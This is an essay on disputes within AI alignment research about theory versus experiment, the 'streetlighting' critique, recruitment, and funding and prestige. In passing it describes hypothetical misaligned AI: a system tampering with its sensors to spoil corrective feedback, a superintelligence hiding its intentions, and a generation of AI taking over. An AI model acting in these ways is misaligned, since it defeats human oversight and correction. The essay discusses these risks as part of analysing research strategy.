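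Theorists are also well represented at the new Alignment Journal, which is peer-reviewed and pays its reviewers. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with MIRI's support, is on its senior editorial board. Its advisers include Christiano, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Journals usually seek editors who will impress potential authors, so these choices are a modest sign that alignment researchers respect theory more than its share of jobs suggests.

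### Theory when AI can prove theorems

By December 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems. The Singularity Institute had prioritized mathematical talent, and ARC still tested for it. AI had recently taken over much of the coding in AI research, and theorists had reason to wonder whether it would take over their work too.

Skill at proving theorems may lose most of its value, and Christiano expects that it eventually will. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI "obsoletes our labor". Engineers and managers would also lose their advantage, and he did not say that theorists would lose theirs first.

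AI could also make theory fast enough to matter, as Jeremy Gillen's agent foundations team at Resolution hopes. Christiano says that AI can do more and more of ARC's technical work, and ARC's researchers already rely on it heavily. In 2026 he advertised for an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools and make sure that ARC was "automating ourselves as quickly as possible". ARC also invited engineers interested in automating its research to get in touch, but had no timeline for hiring them. Engineers were therefore becoming useful even to one of the field's most theoretical groups, where they would help to automate some of the theorists' work.

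A third possibility is that choosing the questions becomes the scarce skill. Christiano is doing theory now partly because he fears that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may not understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem quickly enough to trust it. Patel describes the hope that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves. Christiano doubts that people should leave everything until then, because they will be short of time and attention.

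ARC's history supports the third prediction best. ARC had the basic algorithm for its estimates in 2022, but made it work well only after choosing a better goal three years later. In 2023 it described much of its research as lying between exact mathematical problems and informal questions. An AI that proves theorems can take over the exact problems immediately, but someone must first turn the informal questions into mathematics.

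But a well-chosen goal also makes a problem easier to automate. Once ARC had decided to beat random sampling, it could score any algorithm automatically, and an AI could try thousands of them. The 2026 contest was a small test of this, because entrants could use language models. One entrant who had worked with both Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol recalled that Sol had not found any significant improvements on its own, though this is only one person's recollection of one model.

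Another outsider replied to Christiano's post with a summary, written by Fable, of some private software. The software had supposedly calculated the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo networks from their weights, including the one with 432 parameters. The outsider offered to show ARC the code. Even if the calculated accuracies are right, someone who knows what ARC means by an explanation will have to decide whether the software provides one.

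## The dispute over whether the field chose easy problems, 2023–2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, criticised almost the whole field in 2023, including ARC's mathematics. He thought there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and that hardly any of them were working on the central difficulty. Companies trained their models on people's judgements of the models' answers, but future models might give answers that nobody could judge. For example, a model might propose a long series of actions and some code for running a business, and the owner would need to know whether the plan broke any laws. Aschenbrenner complained that many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, while most of the others were working on methods that would predictably fail when people could no longer judge the answers.

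He wanted more experiments. He described ARC's approach as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs", and pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks. He expected progress in alignment to come the same way. One of his examples was a method for detecting, without human supervision, whether a model is being honest. The researchers started with an idea that might still work on a superhuman model, then tested it on current ones.

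The history of deep learning supports Aschenbrenner less than it seems to. Researchers can tell from a model's score whether a trick makes it better at a task, but they may not find out if a trick only makes a superhuman model seem honest. Aschenbrenner was aware of this problem and thought improvising as models improved should be the backup plan rather than the main one.

He also called Christiano "the single most respected alignment researcher in most circles", and thought interpretability was probably the most widely respected kind of work. OpenAI had about seven people on its scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 staff, and he said they were not the company's most legendary researchers. If he was right, a theorist still had the most prestige in the field in 2023, although Christiano was also known for his experiments.

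### Why researchers might choose easy problems

John Wentworth agreed that most alignment researchers were avoiding the central difficulty, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he accused them of streetlighting, which means choosing problems that are easy to make progress on over those that matter most. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

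Wentworth linked to earlier essays that argued for the accusation instead of trying to prove it himself, and apologised for speculating unfairly about what other people were thinking. He wanted to explain how the field had ended up this way, and began with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's founding problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges, and produces some modest results. Funders can see Bob's results, so they keep paying him. As this repeats, nearly everyone left in the field is like Bob, whether or not Bob's work is useful.

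He had no figures on how many people had left the field as Alice did. Funders who spoke to MATS in early 2024 wanted fewer speculative new agendas, which is some evidence that funders behave as he described. But he admitted that the same process would also occur if the easy problems were the right ones. The process would explain why visible progress is a poor sign of importance, but it would not show that Bob's problem is unimportant.

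When LessWrong members later reviewed the forum's posts from 2024, one called much of this supposed streetlighting "correct prioritization by tractability". If solving one problem would reduce the risk ten times as much as solving another, but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to solve it, the easier problem is the better choice. But if AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves the harder problem, solving the easier one might gain nothing. Wentworth seems to believe something close to this, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether partial successes add up to a lower risk.

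Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recalled language researchers who had insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so were not progress towards real intelligence. They had reasons for this view, but the networks turned out to be a big step forward. Gao also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference were useless for building AGI, yet the technology was advancing alarmingly fast, so a field can succeed even when much of its work is bad.

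Wentworth replied that he was less worried about the amount of bad work than about its popularity. He proposed asking whether research would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem and AI had changed unpredictably. Gao answered that the most popular ideas in AI had often been wrong too, and that many academics had disliked GPT-2. They agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said that if the field had ten times as long as he expected, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems, so he was not objecting to experiments as such.

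Wentworth then turned to the AI companies, imagining a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory is incompatible with racing, but Sam can stretch Paul's theory to allow it, so he adopts that distorted version. The names clearly refer to real people, but Wentworth gave no evidence about any real decision.

Even the reviewer who defended tractability agreed that the companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gave some first-hand evidence in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He remembered Sam Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by using up spare computing power that might otherwise allow a sudden jump later. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip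 factories, which would create more computing power. His memory suggests that convenient arguments met little resistance at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that those arguments determined which safety research people did there. Ngo also understood that Paul Christiano had opposed scaling up GPT-2.

Wentworth thought many newcomers also turn away from hard problems by reflex. A third invented researcher, Carol, notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors also ruins the feedback people would use to correct it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without that feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI.

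This step is mostly conjecture. Wentworth mentioned a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt and apparently often convinced themselves that a level was impossible without some simplifying assumption, but this evidence was second-hand and only about a game. He also said that people argued out of one excuse will promptly find another. That makes the theory very hard to refute, because he can treat any defence of an easier problem as an excuse. One commenter who shared many of his worries had a simpler explanation. The commenter had met extremely smart people who were probably good at hard problems but had never thought much about what would make superintelligent AI go well.

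### The physics postdoc standard

Wentworth mainly blamed recruiting. As he understood it, most newcomers in recent years had arrived through university effective altruism clubs, whose members he described as "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". He thought they were not skilled enough to see a way into the hard problems. He believed that doing so took roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc.

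This was a standard of skill rather than a formal requirement, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. He had tried to train people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. Unlike the Olympiad standard of 2012, his depended on knowledge as well as talent. He also said, without offering evidence, that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, did not show a comparable level of general skill.

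The reviewer who defended tractability said Wentworth was wrong about several things anyone could check, including the technical background of MATS scholars. The reviewer gave no figures, but 28% of applicants to one recent MATS round had doctorates, which hardly fits a picture of ordinary undergraduates. However, Wentworth was describing the student clubs, and MATS rejects most of its applicants. He could be right about the clubs and still be wrong about the people who go on to do research.

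Another reply came from someone who had recruited for AI safety in France. About two years earlier, they had selected mainly for raw intelligence, approaching Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. They now saw little correlation between a very high IQ and good work over the long term. The people who eventually succeeded in the field, who were not the top students, were motivated, reasoned well, had read Yudkowsky's essays, were involved in effective altruism and were willing to publish their work online. The recruiter also doubted that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had helped safety much during his time at OpenAI.

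These observations count against selecting for intelligence alone, but they are not a good test of Wentworth's proposal. The French recruits were mostly students, as the recruiter acknowledged, while Wentworth wanted people who had already studied technical subjects for years. The recruiter also did not say how many people they had followed or how they had judged success. Aaronson is a single case, and he is not a physicist.

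Wentworth's main evidence that suitable people existed was ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He wrote that most attendees saw ways to tackle the hard problems and that many were making progress, but he did not explain how an outsider could check that the progress was real. He also said that theorists were not the only people who could do this work.

One commenter called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and believed alignment research had made contact with reality only when people began experimenting on real models. Agent foundations researchers sometimes assumed unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world, and neural networks have neither. The commenter thought even an accurate theory of such agents would have been impossible to put into practice. This fairly describes some of the older work, but MIRI's researchers had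 also tried to remove both assumptions, for example with Cartesian frames.

The same commenter said people had stayed with theory for so long because it was fun to speculate about and experiments involve more drudgery. The commenter had taken too long to give up theory for the same reason. If this explanation is right, researchers can avoid tedious work as well as difficult work, and some of the theorists may have been avoiding the tedium of experiments.

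### The disagreement among theorists

Some objections came from people Wentworth had praised. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, was flattered that Wentworth liked it but uncomfortable that it was being drawn into an "alignment culture war". He believed that theoretical research was important and neglected, but he also thought that debate was vitally important, that some interpretability methods were exciting, and that demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour probably influenced policy more than long essays did. He admitted that theory might come too late or fail completely while more ordinary methods succeeded.

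Gietelink Oldenziel worried that parts of the rationalist community were dismissive of mainstream work. This attitude had long existed around MIRI, but he thought it was getting worse as AI safety became more mainstream and the rationalists lost relative influence. If he was right, some theorists looked down on experiments partly because they no longer led the field. This was his impression, but as an advocate of theory he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. He also feared that contempt would make it harder to win support for agent foundations.

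He quoted a comment by Adam Shai, who also disagreed with much of the mainstream approach. Shai thought that anyone who rejected it had to show what was wrong with it or do something better. He warned such people, himself included, against becoming a permanent "outsider who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

One person answered Gietelink Oldenziel that experimental safety research was valuable but far less neglected than theory, so an additional researcher would now do more good in theory. They shared Wentworth's fear that theorists would find it increasingly hard to attract talent and resources. Another commenter said they had told tens or hundreds of newcomers about what they saw as fatal flaws in current approaches, and that nearly all of them then ignored the flaws. This commenter complained that the field gave little money, young talent or social support to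 questions about how a mind's internal structure determines what it does. They replied "I don't believe you" when Gietelink Oldenziel said that the researchers concerned understood the problem very well.

The claim that theory was neglected had good support at the time. Very few posts were about agent foundations, and MIRI had let its agent foundations team go six months earlier. According to Jan Kulveit's later account, members of ACS, a Prague group that studies complex systems, had several ideas in early 2023 that would have made language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of these ideas and kept working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit thought pursuing the ideas would probably have made the members richer and more famous. The group had trouble keeping people and finding money, and it got almost no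 credit for not pursuing them.

Funding has since improved. Kulveit said that ACS had received more funding in 2026 and was growing reasonably fast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founders believed, as Aschenbrenner had three years before, that alignment was "not on track", and they planned to pursue several under-resourced lines of research. These are only two organisations, but together with the British grants they suggest that theory had stopped losing support in at least some places.

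It is harder to say who was more respected. In the discussion that included Kulveit's comment, one person claimed that people who had worked early at the AI companies received much more respect than MIRI's staff. They wrote that nobody was offering Scott Garrabrant podcast interviews, although he was more intelligent and lucid than the company employees they had met. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was surprised. He said that the people around him held work at an AI company seriously against someone, and that he was much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event. A third person suggested that both were right about different groups. In the circle around MIRI and LessWrong, people needed an excuse for working at an AI company, while in the larger professional community the companies' staff looked like the experts and had most of the money.

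Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had never worked for an AI company and still got plenty of attention, and thought Garrabrant was less prominent because his work was so technical. If that is right, invitations to speak depend on both how easily the public can follow a subject and how much colleagues admire it.

### Whether theory needs experiments

In August 2025 theorists and their critics argued more carefully in the comments on Altair's *Agent foundations*, whose full title describes the subject as "not really math, not really science". Altair saw Turing's theory of computation as the model to follow, and wrote that an experiment in agent foundations would be like "checking a box on a bureaucratic form".

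The critic who asked why such work deserved money or status also raised the more basic objection that for every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, there are vast numbers of similar-looking models that don't, and only observation can tell them apart. People remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. The critic thought there was already plenty to observe, since humans behave like agents pursuing goals in some ways and not in others. The critic wanted a theory of agents to predict which.

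A forum user called aysja defended the theorists by pointing out that Einstein and Galileo developed several of their central ideas through thought experiments. Aysja also cited Erwin Schrödinger, who reasoned that hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure that does not simply repeat, about a decade before anyone worked out the structure of DNA. Aysja agreed that most theories are forgotten, but argued that most experiments are too, and that a few great successes may make up for many failures.

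The critic answered that those theories succeeded because scientists later tested them and threw out the ones that failed. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment could keep proving correct theorems without ever learning that they were about the wrong thing. This is a good answer to Altair's remark about box-checking, but it doesn't refute most of aysja's point. Schrödinger could come up with his idea without first running an experiment, though he needed biologists to confirm it. The history supports doing theory early, as long as someone eventually tests it.

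Elsewhere the critic had written that they were sometimes tempted to call all non-experimental work streetlighting, because theorists study simplified models that leave out the awkward details. Machine learning has real cases where theorists, too, chose problems because they could make progress on them. Ngo (2026) noted in *What just happened* that until recently nearly all theorists of reinforcement learning studied programs that can keep a table with a separate entry for every situation. Most interesting problems have far too many situations for that, but the tables made it easier to prove theorems.

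### Ngo's distinction between science and engineering

Ngo dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. He worked as a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher before taking up agent foundations around 2024. In 2026 he began a series of essays about how alignment research had changed from trying to solve a hard scientific problem to gradually improving existing systems.

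Ngo used "science" to mean the search for new concepts that explain a lot, whether through experiments, mathematics or philosophy. He later said he favoured forming hypotheses and investigating surprising phenomena such as grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to get new cases right long after it has memorised its training examples. Engineers, by contrast, mainly ask whether something will work in the short term. One of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers had told him that the best way to follow their progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was.

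Ngo thought the difference mattered because scientific theories have sometimes held far beyond the cases their inventors studied, as Newton's laws did for planets nobody had yet discovered. A method that makes this year's model behave well has no such record, so he trusted it much less with superintelligence. He named agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at this kind of understanding, but admitted that readers might suspect him of promoting his own work.

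Several readers disputed the history. One pointed out that people had built steam engines more than a century before thermodynamics, and that scientists needed real engines to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but noted that Black was an experimenter, so the example did not help the case for pure theory much. A third thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that motion, life and computation had also looked hopelessly messy until someone found a simple theory, though he accepted that not every field had found one.

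One early contributor to agent foundations made a more modest claim for it. The commenter was presumably Vladimir Slepnev, since he said that the paper on cooperating programs cites him for its main result. He thought the subject had little connection to the AI that companies were now developing, and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. He wrote that it was for someone else to say whether it deserved money or prestige.

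Ngo also blamed the funders for following prestige. According to his figures, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, had explained that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would not attract many people to the field. Ngo objected that the funder was relying on the taste of researchers, most of whom did not yet take the danger seriously.

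This is some of the clearest evidence that prestige affected which research received money, but it concerned the prestige of universities and machine-learning experts, not that of engineers over theorists. The funding decision was also not obviously a mistake, since someone who can't evaluate the mathematics has to ask people who can, and MIRI itself later gave up on agent foundations. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, added that MIRI had planned for years to build a Friendly AI with a small team, and thought more money in 2016 would have paid for that. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai knew of no clear retraction, and cited what a former MIRI researcher had told him.

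Another reader told Ngo that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano, who had expected ordinary machine learning to lead to AGI. Ngo agreed that this prediction had held up well, but he thought people had confused it with a research strategy. He argued that companies might be able to build AGI without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it. He hoped to apply agent foundations to neural networks for this purpose.

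The most direct defence of current methods came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI whose answers people can't easily check. They told Ngo that some of his recommendations seemed "antithetical to real scientific progress". To them, he appeared to pass over simple approaches too quickly and to want to restrict which questions people could ask. Ngo denied wanting restrictions.

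The Anthropic researcher then sketched a plan in which developers build AI in successive generations. At a minimum, the plan requires that no generation takes over. Ngo thought this was fragile because people can't measure how close a system has come to taking over, so the plan would appear to work until it failed. The researcher accepted that it was important to distinguish safety work that had helped from good luck, and thought there had been plenty of luck. They had joined the discussion partly to find further arguments that might persuade them to change what they worked on.

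### What would settle it

Theorists could answer some of their critics by finding their mathematics inside a real model. In 2026 a commenter who had lectured on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo suggested checking, for example, whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction when it produces an answer, and whether Gemini updates its beliefs in the way that infra-Bayesianism describes. The commenter was puzzled that so few people had tried this, since the theories are supposed to apply to any agent. Even a failure would be useful if it showed why the mathematics doesn't fit.

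Experimenters face a similar test with each new generation of models. If their methods keep working as models become more capable, Wentworth's complaint gets weaker. Anthropic failed to transfer its result on supervising stronger models to production scale, which is a small piece of evidence for his view. Even success with the next ten generations would not prove that the methods will work on a system clever enough to hide its intentions. One commenter argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. Another replied that it will probably develop from today's systems, so studying them should still reveal something about its likely form.

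The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people will notice a failure in time to correct it. If they will, they can learn from experiments as they go, and the easy problems are a reasonable place to start. If the first serious failure can't be corrected, they need a reason to trust the system beforehand, and experiments on weaker models may not give them one. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about much the same thing in 2013.

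Wentworth's claims about people would be easier to check. Someone could compare newcomers who start on hard problems with those who start on easy ones, recording who leaves and why, or recruit a group of physicists and ask judges from both sides to assess the group's work a few years later. Nobody seems to have done either.

Wentworth's account is discouraging for newcomers because Alice, who has better judgement than Bob, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves the field. Someone in her position can't easily tell whether she lacks the ability or understands the problem better than the people who are making progress. Wentworth would tell her to spend years studying technical subjects, while Bob gets an encouraging result every few months and may take it as proof that he is qualified.

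In the experimenters' view, people can find out sooner whether they can do the work, because they can try a small project, see whether it works and show it to an employer. The French recruiter's experience suggests that motivation and good reasoning may matter more than top marks. But finishing such a project doesn't show that someone can tell which projects matter. A more sympathetic reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great work without aiming directly at the whole problem. Ngo's career doesn't fit a strict standard of either kind. He says he lacks a strong mathematical background, and he moved into agent foundations after starting out as an engineer.
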